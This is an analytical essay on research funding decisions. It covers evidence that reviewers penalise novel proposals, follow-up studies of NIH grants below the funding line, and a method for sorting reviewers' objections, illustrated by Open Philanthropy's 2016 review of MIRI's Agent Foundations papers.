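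Evaluators scored novel proposals lower on average than ordinary ones, but disagreed about them just as much. If they had merely been unsure what to make of the novel proposals, their scores for those should have been more scattered. A funder therefore cannot find underrated novel proposals just by looking for disagreement.

Boudreau and colleagues conclude that evaluators could not fully grasp unfamiliar ideas and misjudged them by applying knowledge from familiar ones. Their evidence is mostly that other explanations fit worse, though one result in the working paper gives some direct support. Evaluators with more publications were harder on novelty in general, but a little less so when the proposal was close to their own field, where they presumably understood it better. The same test using seniority instead of publications found no such effect.

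A similar account may explain why evaluators who work close to a proposal's topic are harsher. Outsiders can often see a proposal's promise but may miss technical problems that only a specialist would notice. If so, adding more outsiders would raise the average score without making it more accurate.

Nobody followed these proposals to see which ones worked. Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that novel proposals may have had worse prospects, in which case part or all of the penalty was deserved.

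### Risk taking and grant renewals

Azoulay and Greenblatt studied a much larger set of real decisions. They looked at whether the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) renewed R01 grants, its main grants to independent researchers. Their data cover 103,164 grant periods between 1980 and 2015, from 63,101 grants. The NIH renewed about 45%.

They measured risk taking in four ways, using the papers each grant produced. The table compares renewal rates for the riskiest and least risky tenths, after adjusting for the researcher, the institution and the field. The last column shows how much more steeply renewal rates fell as risk rose for new investigators (researchers on their first R01 grant).

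| Measure | What counts as risky | Gap in renewal rate | Extra steepness for new investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | A wide gap between the grant's most and least cited papers | 9.5 points | 32% |
| Disruption | Later papers cite the work but ignore the research it built on | 11.1 points | 15% |
| Pivoting | Keyword pairs that are new to the researcher | 6.9 points | 25% |
| Standing out | Keyword pairs that no other funded researcher in the same area used | 4.0 points | 80% |

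The NIH renewed riskier grants less often on every measure of risk that Azoulay and Greenblatt used. It is less certain that new investigators face an extra penalty. The evidence is borderline for disruptive work, and for pivoting the extra penalty largely disappears after adjusting for how much each researcher published and where. The evidence is clearest for new investigators whose topics differ from everyone else's, and they also seem to face the largest extra penalty.

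A funder should be careful about applying these figures to new applications, because renewal differs from first selection. All of these researchers had already persuaded a panel once. The renewal panel could also see their results, so it may have been marking down disappointing work rather than risk. When Azoulay and Greenblatt also adjusted for the number and quality of papers, the gaps for extreme outcomes and disruption fell by more than half, although the gap for pivoting grew. Some researchers may never have applied for renewal. The data also exclude grants that produced no papers, which probably include some of the riskiest failures.

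Azoulay and Greenblatt think the penalty at first selection is probably larger, because the first panel would already have removed many risky proposals. This is plausible, but they cannot test it with their data.

They also found that novelty improved the chance of renewal, by about as much as risk taking reduced it. This is the strongest evidence against a general novelty penalty. The way they measured novelty may partly explain the result. They counted keyword pairs that had first appeared anywhere within the previous three years, so a researcher who joined a fashionable new topic would have scored well. The medical school experiment counted only pairs that nobody had published. Renewal panels also saw novel ideas that had already led to papers.

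### Other evidence, and when a penalty is justified

The European Research Council (ERC) is a useful test because the European Union set it up to support "high risk/high gain" research. Veugelers and colleagues analysed about 8,700 applications from 2007 to 2013. About one in seven came from a researcher who had published a highly novel paper in the previous five years.

In the raw figures, applicants with a highly novel paper were funded at nearly the same rate as everyone else. But they were also more likely to have a highly cited paper, which the panels strongly favoured. When Veugelers and colleagues compared applicants with similar records, those with a highly novel paper were less likely to be funded. Their estimate implies a chance of about 7% for an applicant who would otherwise have had a 10% chance. Even highly cited researchers did worse if they had also published something highly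 novel. The study measured the novelty of applicants' past papers, though, and a researcher with an unusual publication can still submit a conventional proposal.

Journals seem to view novelty more favorably than grant reviewers do. In *Is Novel Research Worth Doing?* (2022), Teplitskiy and colleagues studied peer review at 49 journals and found that more novel manuscripts were more likely to be accepted. But journal reviewers read finished studies, which have already resolved most of the doubt about whether the idea would work.

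Even a consistent penalty on novel work might be correct. Boudreau and colleagues cite patent research which found that new combinations of technologies did worse on average but produced more of the breakthroughs. Reviewers who expect a novel project to fail may well be right, but the value of success can still make it the better grant. A conventional project with a 20% chance of producing £5 million of value has an expected value of £1 million, while a novel one with a 4% chance of producing £30 million has an expected value of £1.2 million. A reviewer who scored only the chance of success would correctly rank the novel project far below the conventional one, but a funder who followed that ranking would choose the grant with the lower expected value.

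Azoulay and Greenblatt examined whether the NIH's penalty on risky grants was excessive. If panels held risky grants to a higher standard, those that were funded should have turned out better than the safe ones. By one measure they did, since patents generally cited their papers more often. This evidence is suggestive, but it compares averages, and a funder needs to know about the grants just above and below the funding cutoff. Patents are also a poor guide to the value of safety research, much of which nobody would patent.

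The evidence therefore supports a modest correction. It doesn't support treating novelty as a reason to fund something.

### How to make the correction

**Score novelty separately.** The people who judge whether an idea will work should not also rate its novelty, because one opinion will influence the other. Novelty is hard to measure by counting keywords in alignment, because the field has no librarians or fixed list of keywords and much of its literature is outside journals. A funder could instead ask two people who know the field to rate how far each central idea departs from earlier work, from 1 to 5, with a known project as an example of each score. They should also name the closest earlier work they can find. Human raters are harder to fool than a keyword count, which applicants could raise by adding an unrelated topic.

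**Mix near and distant reviewers.** Funders should give every proposal the same mix of reviewers, such as one who works on the topic and one from a neighbouring area, chosen at random within each group. Otherwise a proposal can lose because it happened to draw two specialists. On the experiment's more cautious estimate, a proposal whose reviewers are at the 10th percentile of distance from its topic would score about 0.7 points lower than the same proposal with reviewers at the 90th. That gap is nearly three times the penalty for a one-standard-deviation increase in novelty, so a funder with time to fix only one of the two problems should fix the reviewer mix.

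**Adjust the scores by an amount fixed in advance.** On a 10-point scale, the two results from the experiment give:

corrected score = average score + 0.24 × *n* − 0.86 × (*d* − 0.5).

Here *n* is how many standard deviations the proposal's novelty is above the round's average, and *d* is the reviewers' average distance, from 0 for the closest to 1 for the most distant. If every proposal has the same mix of reviewers, the last term doesn't affect the ranking and the funder can drop it.

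Suppose a novel proposal (*n* = 1.5) scores 6.2 from close reviewers (*d* = 0.2), and a proposal of average novelty scores 6.7 from distant reviewers (*d* = 0.8). Their corrected scores are about 6.8 and 6.4, so the novel proposal now ranks higher.

A funder that accepts the reviewers' doubts about feasibility can use 0.19 instead of 0.24, which corrects only for the rest of the penalty. A funder that trusts the 2016 article's account of how the penalty varies with novelty can correct only the most novel fifth of proposals. In either case, the funder should not mark down the least novel proposals, because the two accounts differ on whether those proposals gain anything.

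The correction applies to reviewers' general impressions of quality. If a specialist has found a faulty step in a proof, the proposal's novelty is no reason to add points back.

### Which decisions would change

The Alignment Project's first round, which shortlisted 101 of about 800 applications, illustrates how much difference this correction would make. In the medical school experiment, 0.24 points was about 0.17 standard deviations of the proposals' average scores. The next table applies a shift of that size to proposals at different ranks, assuming that scores follow a bell curve and that the other proposals' scores stay the same.

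| Rank on reviewers' scores | Rank if one standard deviation more novel than average | Rank if two standard deviations more novel |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 91 | 67 |
| 160 | 125 | 95 |
| 400 | 346 | 294 |
| 760 | 744 | 723 |

The proposal at 120 would make the shortlist with modest novelty, and the one at 160 would need to be among the most novel in the round. The one at 760 could not reach the shortlist through this correction, because it would have to be about 16 standard deviations more novel than average.

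If novelty were unrelated to the scores, correcting every proposal in the round would change about 11 of the 101 places on the shortlist. The funder can calculate the shortlist with and without the correction and have someone reread the 20 or so proposals that move in or out, rather than let the formula decide.

These figures are probably somewhat high for most funders. The medical school had about 14 evaluators per proposal. With only two, the average scores would be more spread out, so the same 0.24 points would move a proposal about a third less.

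The correction also has little effect on the estimated odds of success. In the earlier example, reviewers called 40% of successes and 70% of failures implausible, and a bad verdict lowered a 5% chance of success to 2.9%. If unfamiliarity with novel work raised those rates to 50% and 80%, a bad verdict would lower the chance to 3.2% instead. A funder that wants to support a proposal from the bottom of the ranking therefore needs a separate argument for it, such as a very large value if it succeeds or a good answer to the reviewers' objection.

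### What is uncertain about alignment reviewers

The 0.24 figure comes from medical researchers judging short proposals about one disease, and the penalty among alignment reviewers could be larger, smaller or absent. The limited evidence from *TASTE* points the other way, since its safety researchers tended to prefer the proposals that AI models rated as more novel. But their instructions penalised unoriginal ideas, and *TASTE* probably contained few very unusual proposals. In the 2016 account of the medical school experiment, a little novelty also raised scores, and the penalty appeared mainly among the most novel fifth of proposals.

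Distance could also have a different effect in alignment. The medical evaluators did not know whose proposals they were reading, but alignment is a small field and applicants to the Alignment Project had to list their earlier work, so a close reviewer may well recognise a friend or a rival. Boudreau and colleagues point to Danielle Li's study of NIH committees, which knew who the applicants were. Applicants who had cited committee members were more likely to win grants, the opposite of what the blinded experiment would suggest. The committees also seemed to judge those applicants' work more accurately, so excluding close reviewers would have made their judgments less accurate. In alignment, a reviewer may be close to a proposal's topic but belong to a rival school of thought, and keywords would not distinguish that reviewer from one who shares the proposal's approach.

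A large funder could measure both effects in its own rounds by assigning reviewers at random and recording novelty and distance. If scores varied as they did at the medical school, the funder would need roughly 600 proposals with two reviews each to have a good chance of detecting a novelty penalty of 0.24 points. The Alignment Project's first round was big enough for that. A smaller funder would have to combine several rounds or pool its scores with those of other funders, and until then it should treat 0.24 as provisional.

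## Look at what became of low-ranked and rejected proposals

A funder might back a low-ranked proposal because it believes reviewers often reject work that would have succeeded. To test that belief, it would need to know how often rejected proposals would have succeeded if funded, especially those rejected because reviewers thought the central idea would fail.

Researchers have come fairly close to measuring the hit rate of proposals that narrowly missed funding, but they have almost no evidence about proposals that reviewers found implausible.

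### Why the hit rate is hard to measure

Most declined proposals never become projects, so there is no result to count. Others go ahead with a different funder, a smaller budget or a new method, and if they succeed, it is unclear whether that counts as a success for the proposal that reviewers rejected.

Decullier, Huot and Chapuis (2014), in *Fate of Protocols Submitted to a French National Funding Scheme*, tried to follow all 488 proposals that French hospitals submitted to the 2000 round of a national clinical research programme. They could study 481, of which the programme had funded 101. Eight to ten years later, research assistants asked the investigators what had happened to their proposals and got answers about 366.

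| | Funded by the programme | Declined by the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators who answered | 86% | 73% |
| Projects that started | 90% | 40% |
| Started projects that led to a paper | 63% | 61% |
| All projects that led to a paper | About 55% | About 24% |

Once a declined project started, it was about as likely to produce a paper as a funded one. But the declined projects that started were not typical, because some had won money from another funder, which meant a second set of reviewers had approved them. When investigators reported no funding from any source, only 23% of projects started. A published paper is also a much lower standard of success than a hit.

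The projects that never started leave a gap that no follow-up can fill. Let *c* be the share of declined proposals that go ahead anyway, *h*₁ their hit rate, and *h*₂ the hit rate that the rest would have had with funding. The hit rate of all the declined proposals is then

*c* × *h*₁ + (1 − *c*) × *h*₂.

Researchers can observe *c* and *h*₁ but not *h*₂. Suppose *c* is 40%, as in the French programme, and *h*₁ is 5% (an invented figure). The overall rate is 2% if all the other proposals would have failed, and 5% if they would have done equally well. It is above 5% if they would have done better, which could happen if every funder avoids the most unusual ideas.

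In AI safety, *c* probably varies a lot between kinds of project. A researcher can test a small language model in their spare time without a grant, but a project that needs a team and a large computing budget will usually stop if the funder rejects it.

### When the NIH funded proposals below its line

A funder whose budget rises unexpectedly may pay for projects it had already declined, which can show how some rejected proposals turn out. In February 2009 the US Congress passed a stimulus law that gave the NIH $10.4 billion to spend within two years. The NIH used part of it on applications that reviewers had judged worthy but that had fallen below the funding line. By its own count, it made 3,869 such awards in 2009, worth $1.41 billion.

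The NIH did not go very far down its rankings. It gives each application a percentile, and one at the 15th percentile is roughly 15% of the way down the list. The NHLBI, its institute for heart, lung and blood research, planned to extend its funding cutoff from the 15th percentile to the 25th, or to the 35th for early-career researchers. For most of this money, it also wanted projects that could make significant advances with a two-year grant.

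*Project Selection in NIH* (Park, Lee and Kim, 2014) compared these stimulus projects with regular ones across the whole agency. *Citation impact of NHLBI R01 grants* (Danthi, Wu and colleagues, 2015) made the same comparison for one type of grant at the heart institute. A much smaller comparison covers companies that applied for the NIH's small-business grants.

| Comparison | Below the line | Regular | How those below the line did |
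|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 2,790 projects | 9,866 projects | 13.8% fewer citations per dollar |
| Danthi and colleagues | 165 grants | 458 grants | No clear difference in citations per dollar |
| Small businesses | 19 companies | 479 companies | 11% raised venture capital, against 17% |

Park and colleagues' most useful result for a funder looking for hits is the share of projects that produced a paper in the top 5% of their sample by citations. Among projects that had published anything, that share was about 6% for regular projects and about 4% for stimulus projects. By this measure, the hit rate just below the funding line was about two-thirds of the rate above it.

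That ratio may be too pessimistic. About 97% of the stimulus projects ended within two years, compared with 35% of the regular ones, so they had less time to produce anything. The regular group also included the NIH's strongest applications. The gap between projects just above the line and those just below it was probably smaller, but Park and colleagues lacked the scores to check.

When they adjusted for project length, team size, the investigators' earlier grants and other features, most of the differences disappeared. They suggest that the NIH may have little insight beyond what can be learned from those features. But they measured team size by counting the authors on each project's papers, and projects that publish more usually have more authors, so the adjustment may have removed part of the difference in quality they were trying to measure.

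Danthi and colleagues found no gap in citation impact per dollar between the heart institute's stimulus grants and regular grants. The stimulus grants were smaller, with a median of $1.03 million against $1.87 million, and shorter, with a median of 3.0 years against 4.9. Their median citation impact per $1 million was 2.15, against 2.03 for regular grants. Danthi and colleagues studied only R01 grants. For those grants, the results of Park and colleagues imply a gap of nearly 20% per dollar in favour of regular projects, so the two studies conflict.

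Part of the conflict may be chance, because results varied so much between grants that a comparison with 165 stimulus grants could easily miss a gap of 10% or 15%. The measures also differ, since Park and colleagues counted citations to each project's most cited paper, while Danthi and colleagues combined all of a grant's papers and adjusted for field and year. A median also doesn't capture rare, very large successes. The figures from Park and colleagues are the better guide to hits.

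The small-business comparison adds little. Two of the 19 stimulus companies raised venture capital within four years, and none went public or was acquired. Their later patents drew more than twice as many citations as those of the regular winners, but only seven of the 19 had any patents in that period. In a summary for SSTI, a US organisation that follows innovation policy, Gowder concludes from the comparison that funding more low-scoring companies would not have lowered quality. Nineteen companies are too few to show that, because if one more had raised venture capital, the rate would have risen from 11% to 16%.

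Park and colleagues also found that citations varied more among regular projects than among stimulus projects. If the NIH had been ranking its riskiest worthy applications below the funding cutoff, citations should have varied more among the stimulus projects. This finding is hard to reconcile with the evidence that the NIH renewed risky grants less often. But reviewers had judged every stimulus project in these comparisons worthy of funding, and they would probably have rejected an application whose central idea they dismissed.

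### Whether scores predict results among funded grants

A funder could also look for a trend among the grants it made. If results get steadily worse as scores get worse, it could extend the trend to the proposals it declined.

Li and Agha (2015), annotated in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*, tested whether better review scores predicted better results among 137,215 R01 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They compared grants that the same committee had reviewed in the same year, and adjusted for the applicant's publications, earlier grants, career stage and institution. A score that was worse by one standard deviation, or about 10 percentile points, was associated with 7% fewer papers, 15% fewer citations and 22% fewer papers in the top 0.1% by citations, so scores predicted exceptional results more strongly than ordinary ones.

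Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and drew a much less favourable conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better, because the NIH's funding lines seldom go beyond that. Within this group, scores accounted for only about 1% of the variation in citations. Given one grant with above-median citations and one with below-median citations, choosing by score would pick the more cited grant 54% of the time. Of the grants with the best possible percentile, zero, 17% had produced no citations.

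These results are compatible. Grants in Li and Agha's data drew an average of 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574, so a 15% fall is about 44 citations. That difference adds up across thousands of grants, but it barely helps predict which of two grants will do better. In the earlier table of reviewers' skill, the judgment of reviewers who chose correctly 55% of the time lowered the estimated chance of success only from 5% to 4.3%.

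Fang and colleagues' figure may understate how useful reviewers can be to a funder that wants hits. Hits are rare, while half of all grants beat the median, and Li and Agha found that scores were most informative about the rarest successes. Fang and colleagues also left out the worst-scoring applications, which are presumably the easiest to tell from the best.

Neither analysis includes any rejected applications. Li and Agha acknowledge this but think the NIH is unlikely to systematically reject high-potential work, because better scores were associated with better results among funded grants. That inference assumes the trend continues below the funding cutoff, which their own results give reason to doubt. Grants ranked at the very top produced about 0.05 more papers each in the top 0.1% than grants at the 10th percentile, enough to double the average. The difference between the 20th and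 30th percentiles was only 0.0004.

Beyond the 50th percentile the trend reversed, and worse scores went with more citations. Only about 1% of the grants (roughly 1,400) had scores that bad. NIH staff funded them as exceptions, presumably because they saw something the committees missed or undervalued. Li and Agha adjusted for the applicants' records, so the staff were probably not just picking well-known scientists.

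These exceptions are the best evidence in these studies about proposals that scored very badly. They suggest that someone with a specific reason to overrule reviewers can find good projects low in the ranking. They do not show how often low-scoring proposals succeed in general, because the staff chose very few of them.

### People who narrowly missed a grant

Studies of researchers who narrowly missed a grant follow their careers, so they don't show what became of the ideas in their proposals. In 2019, Wang, Jones and Wang compared early-career scientists who had narrowly missed NIH funding with others who had narrowly won it. Among those who later applied again, the ones who had missed out went on to publish more highly cited work. One popular interpretation was that failure had made them stronger.

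The same pattern appears in a much larger dataset of 109,624 applications to 14 programmes at six funders in Europe and North America, but only among people who applied again. Among everyone near the funding line, the two groups' later papers have similar citation rates. The unfunded researchers who reapplied also tended to have better-cited work before the first decision than the funded researchers who reapplied, so the rejection cannot have caused all of the difference. The result varied between funders, and in a model covering all applicants it depended on the assumed strength of the link between citations and quality.

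This pattern can arise even if failure has no benefit. Suppose 100 funded and 100 unfunded researchers are equally good, and in each group half average 20 citations per paper and half average 10. All the funded researchers apply again, so their average stays at 15. But if half of the weaker unfunded researchers drop out and the rest of the unfunded group applies again, the average among those who return rises to about 16.7.

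*The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2007) estimated that winning a standard NIH research grant led to about one extra paper over five years, an increase of 7%. This suggests that many rejected applicants found other ways to support their research.

This evidence doesn't show what happened to the rejected ideas. A scientist who abandoned an implausible proposal, won money for a conventional one and published well would appear in the data as a successful recovery. If a different laboratory later proved the abandoned idea right, the data would not link that success to the rejection. Applicants near the funding line had also scored fairly well, so few of them can have proposed something that reviewers thought hopeless.

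### A second opinion on rejected long shots

Coefficient Giving once searched another funder's rejected proposals for long shots. The NIH's Transformative Research Awards, a programme for unusually risky research, typically funded 8 to 12 of the 150 to 300 proposals received each year. In 2016 the NIH told unsuccessful applicants that they could resubmit to Coefficient Giving, and more than half did. According to Coefficient Giving's *Scientific Research Grants from the 2016 NIH Transformative Research Award RFP*, staff reviewed the 120 resubmitted proposals and chose four to fund, for a total of $10.8 million.

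Coefficient Giving's and the NIH's opinions of the rejected proposals were almost unrelated. Coefficient Giving's staff kept some of the proposals after a first reading and dropped the rest, and about half of each group had failed at the NIH's first stage. Youngs (2017), in *Our ‘Second Chance’ Program for NIH Transformative Research Applicants*, suggests that the criteria differed, since her team wanted the largest humanitarian benefit while the NIH wanted to overturn established ideas. The two funders agreed more about the 12 proposals the NIH funded. When the staff rated the public abstracts of these proposals without knowing how the NIH had ranked them, all 12 scored well enough that they would have passed Coefficient Giving's first stage.

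A rejection from one funder therefore gave another little guidance about which of the remaining proposals it would like. Only the results of the four proposals that Coefficient Giving chose could show whether the NIH was wrong to reject them.

The results so far are incomplete. The largest grant, of $6.4 million, paid for a trial of a vaccine meant to prevent cancer in pet dogs. The trial enrolled more than 800 dogs, though Youngs had warned that even this was somewhat too few to detect the effects her team thought likely. Calviri (2024), the company developing the vaccine, announced that the trial had finished and called the early results encouraging, but it had not yet published the vaccine's effect on cancer rates. By then, almost eight years had passed since the applicants resubmitted their proposals.

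The programme also drew fewer strange ideas than Coefficient Giving had expected. Its scientific advisers thought many proposals were about as novel as those in an ordinary competition, perhaps because applicants had written them to get past a panel. If so, even a complete follow-up of rejected proposals would miss the ideas that researchers were afraid to submit.

### What stories of rejected breakthroughs can show

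Many people know about missed hits (rejected proposals whose ideas later succeeded) only from famous stories. Good Science Project's *Why Science Funders Should Try to Learn from Past Experience* collects nearly twenty of these stories, mostly from interviews and scientists' recollections.

In 1980, Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund several projects, including one on gene targeting, a way to alter a chosen gene. The reviewers were "unequivocally negative" about that project, but the NIH funded the application for its other aims. Capecchi put almost all his effort into gene targeting anyway, which he could do only because the grant gave him enough freedom to disregard the reviewers. When he applied again in 1984, the reviewers wrote that they were glad he had ignored their advice, and the work later won him a Nobel Prize. This is one of the most informative cases because Capecchi himself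 carried out the idea the reviewers had dismissed, so their doubt about it was clearly mistaken.

Patrick Brown's case is less clear. In 1992 he proposed genetic microarrays, which measure the activity of many genes at once, and received the worst score he had ever seen. The reviewers thought the proposal was "too ambitious", which could mean that they doubted the idea, the budget or his ability to carry it out. Rejected ideas can still find funding. Ed Boyden developed expansion microscopy, which enlarges a sample so that a microscope can reveal finer detail. Nine of his first ten grant applications failed before Coefficient Giving gave him nearly $3 million in 2016, through connections that he called "largely luck driven".

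Such stories show that experts can confidently reject an idea that works, and that some of these ideas survive only by luck. We cannot tell from them how often this happens, because they cover only ideas that eventually succeeded.

Past rejections are also unremarkable. If panels decided each application by tossing a coin, only about one scientist in 1,000 would get through ten applications without a rejection. Almost every Nobel laureate could therefore describe a past rejection, even if reviewers misjudged laureates no more often than they misjudged other scientists.

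A list of stories also can't establish how often reviewers miss hits. If the twenty cases came from 800,000 rejections over forty years, the rate would be one in 40,000. The true rate must be higher, because the list leaves out ideas that nobody ever funded and that therefore made no scientist famous. Nobody knows how many of those ideas there are.

The collection's author accepts that the stories may be unrepresentative, though he doubts it, and proposes a better study. Independent researchers would list notable rejected proposals, find similar ones that funders considered at about the same time, and look for differences that reviewers could have noticed. This could show whether the rejected proposals that succeeded have anything in common. It would not measure how common they are, because the researchers would have picked the successes first. To measure that, they would need to find out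 what became of all the rejected proposals, or a random sample of them.

### Who can study the rejected proposals

Funders rarely let outsiders see what they turned down. Another article from the Good Science Project describes how the NIH cited confidentiality when it refused in 2022 to give reviewers' scores to the US National Academies, which were evaluating its small-business grants. A year later the Academies criticised the National Science Foundation for withholding applicant data that the law required it to share. Researchers who get access to such data sometimes have to let the agency veto their publications.

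Applicants have their own reason to want secrecy, since a rival might steal an unfunded idea. The article's two authors reply that anonymous reviewers can already read such ideas, and that a dated public record would help prove who thought of them first. They argue that abstracts and scores should be available by default to qualified researchers, if necessary through secure systems like those the US Census Bureau uses for confidential data.

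Some funders have asked applicants for permission to publish their proposals. The Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, published 137 of 172 eligible submissions to one of its funds. In a similar Dutch trial in 2021, applicants agreed in 67 of 167 cases. Open Grants, a database of proposals contributed by the researchers who wrote them, holds 290, but only 65 are listed as unfunded. People who are embarrassed by a proposal, or who still hope to carry it out quietly, are probably less likely to share it, so these collections cannot provide a hit rate either.

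In December 2024 the NIH announced a pilot programme that would give researchers who study science access to its internal data "if appropriate". If the data include rejected applications and the reviewers' comments, these researchers could separate proposals that reviewers thought would fail from those they thought were less important.

### What to assume about a declined proposal

Nearly all of these studies concern biomedical research or health-related businesses, and none followed applications that an AI safety funder had declined. Most measured success by papers, citations or patents. A funder can still use the rough pattern from the NIH if it treats proposals near the funding cutoff separately from the rest.

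The Alignment Project funded 60 of the 101 proposals that it shortlisted, so the other 41 came fairly close to being funded. Suppose 10% of the 60 become hits, as in the earlier illustration, and the 41 would have succeeded two-thirds as often. The 41 would then include two or three missed hits. At £450,000 per grant, each hit would cost £4.5 million among the funded proposals and about £6.8 million among the 41. A funder that values a hit at much more than £6.8 million should want to fund more proposals if it can raise the money, even if it thinks its reviewers made no mistake.

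The same calculation is not possible for the 700 or so applications that failed at the first stage. The heart institute's extension from the 15th percentile to the 25th would cover ranks 120 to 200 in a round of 800. Its results don't apply to an application ranked 600th, let alone one that a reviewer marked as unworkable.

For those applications, the funder can still work out the minimum chance of success that would justify the grant, but it can't use a published hit rate to determine whether a particular proposal reaches that level. It has to judge that from the reviewers' reasons.

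## Find out why the reviewers object

A reviewer who calls a proposal "unlikely to work" may have found a flaw in a proof, or may only disagree with the applicant about what future AI will be like. These objections call for different responses, because another expert can check a proof within days, while a disagreement about future AI may remain unresolved long after the funder has to decide.

### Questions for each reviewer

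When a reviewer marks a proposal as implausible, the funder should ask:

1. Which step is most likely to fail?
2. How likely is that step to fail if everything before it works?
3. What evidence would change your mind?

Reviewers should answer in writing before they talk to each other. Discussion can help afterwards, as it did for the most confident researchers in *TASTE*.

An idea can't be more likely to work as proposed than its weakest step, so if that step has an 80% chance of failing, the idea has at most a 20% chance of working. Some reviewers who write "unlikely" will mean something close to 20%, which may be high enough to justify funding a long shot. The funder can tell from the reviewer's answer about evidence whether a cheap test could resolve the doubt.

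The funder can then sort the objections. A single review often contains several kinds.

| Objection | How to recognise it | What the funder should do |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated error | The reviewer points to a particular step and shows why it fails | Ask the applicant for a repair and the reviewer to check it. Decline if the central idea needs the step and nobody can repair it |
| Conflict with known results | The reviewer names a theorem or experiment that the idea seems to contradict | Ask another expert whether the result covers this case. If it does, decline unless the applicant can show that the result is wrong |
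| Disputed premise about future AI | The objection depends on how later systems will be built or behave | Choose a probability for the premise separately, and use the reviewer's judgement for the rest |
| Lack of evidence either way | The reviewer cannot say why the idea would fail, only that nobody has shown it works | Go back to the success rate of comparable projects, and pay for a small test if one exists |
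| Misreading | The proposal does not make the claim, or already answers the objection | Show the reviewer the passage and ask for a new verdict |

Funders should give a lack of evidence less weight than reviewers tend to give it. Almost every new idea lacks evidence, including the ones that later succeed, so the lack barely changes the odds that a proposal will work. If a reviewer has misread the proposal, funders should still consider the rest of the review, because the reviewer may have other doubts that correcting the mistake wouldn't resolve.

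Someone other than the proposal's main supporter should sort the objections, because a supporter could easily protect the proposal by calling every criticism a disputed premise.

### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, was one of the first groups to work on AI alignment. From 2013 it concentrated on a research agenda called Agent Foundations, in which it tried to work out mathematically how an ideal reasoner should think and make decisions. In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers.

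Few people were clearly qualified to judge the work, so Open Philanthropy recruited twelve reviewers. Four were its own technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. The others were seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The advisers and staff then met for a day to compare impressions.

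MIRI supplied five recent papers or results. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, partly to see what an extra hire might contribute and partly to avoid work that Christiano had helped write. Four of the five were about logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove, such as a claim about a very distant digit of pi.

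| Work | Aim | Reviewers' reaction |
|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | Let a computer proof system reason about its own proofs | Technically impressive, but the advisers doubted that future AI would face the problem |
| *Optimal Predictors* (draft) | Estimate answers that are too costly to compute exactly | Very mixed |
| *Inductive Coherence* | Give probabilities that respect the logical links between statements | Apparently correct, but of little use to a reasoner with limited time |
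| *Asymptotic Convergence* | Learn to predict when answers arrive after longer and longer delays | A modest result with gaps in its proof |
| Logical induction (unpublished) | Give good probabilities to conjectures before anyone can prove them | Seen only by Dewey and Christiano |

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, more tentatively, that its agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research Open Philanthropy could fund. It likened MIRI's total output to what a bright graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

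Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 anyway, partly because it doubted its own verdict. Christiano had thought about these questions the longest of the four advisers, and he tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy also valued having some researchers with unusual views, and thought that a newer MIRI agenda based on machine learning might go better.

Other reasons for the grant had little to do with whether the research would work. Open Philanthropy wanted to recognise MIRI's early writing on alignment and to compensate its senior staff for time spent on the review. It thought any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year was justifiable, and chose one that would signal substantial but limited support. An unknown team with the same papers would presumably have received less, so the grant was only partly a bet on a doubtful idea.

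### What the objections were

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine of the reviews. Soares, then MIRI's executive director, answered them point by point in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016). Together, the two documents include examples of every kind of objection in the sorting table.

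The demonstrated error was in *Asymptotic Convergence*. A reviewer found that the proof treated a random quantity as if it were fixed. The reviewer concluded that the proof did not establish the main result, but that the result could probably be rescued with considerable effort. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor posted clarifications of the disputed steps.

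*Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* seemed to conflict with Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that a rich, consistent logical system cannot prove its own consistency. This might appear to rule out a program that verifies its own successors, but the outside reviewer explained that the theorems still allow a system to check proofs in a slightly different logic. A reviewer who knew only the main result could have rejected the paper for attempting the impossible.

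The same reviewer also noted that nobody had tried the method on a real program that updates itself, and that it might fail at scale in ways that were hard to predict. The reviewer recommended a follow-on project to test the method on one such program, which is the sort of work a funder can pay for.

One objection looks like a misreading. A reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence* asked why MIRI had ignored the simplest standard method, which gives more weight to forecasters with better records. Soares replied that the paper includes an example constructed to show that this method fails.

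The reviewers also contradicted each other about facts. One thought that earlier work already handled unlimited delays, while another knew of no other paper that had considered them. One estimated that an expert would need a couple of weeks to reproduce the results and a month or two to write a correct proof, while the other thought a competent graduate student could derive the results in a day or two. Averaging their scores would have hidden the disagreement about earlier work, which someone could settle by reading the papers.

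In the most useful exchange, one adviser expected future AI to rely on rules of thumb instead of proving theorems, and so doubted that MIRI's problem would arise. Soares agreed that practical systems would almost certainly not be based on logic. He thought they actually disagreed about how hard it would be to align a system without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and about whether basic research could change which kind of AI came first. A funder that had stopped at the adviser's objection would have investigated a point on which both sides agreed.

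Soares drafted these comments after Open Philanthropy had decided on the 2016 grant, though MIRI's staff had talked with the funder at length during the review.

### MIRI's complaint about the evidence

Soares also objected to the choice of papers. In the comments on MIRI's 2016 fundraising appeal, he wrote that *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* were interesting mainly as a pair. Each used a simple method to get one desirable kind of reasoning, but the two methods were incompatible. He thought the hard part was noticing this, which led to logical induction. The reviewers had instead judged the difficulty of each paper's mathematics, and one of the proofs had taken less than a week.

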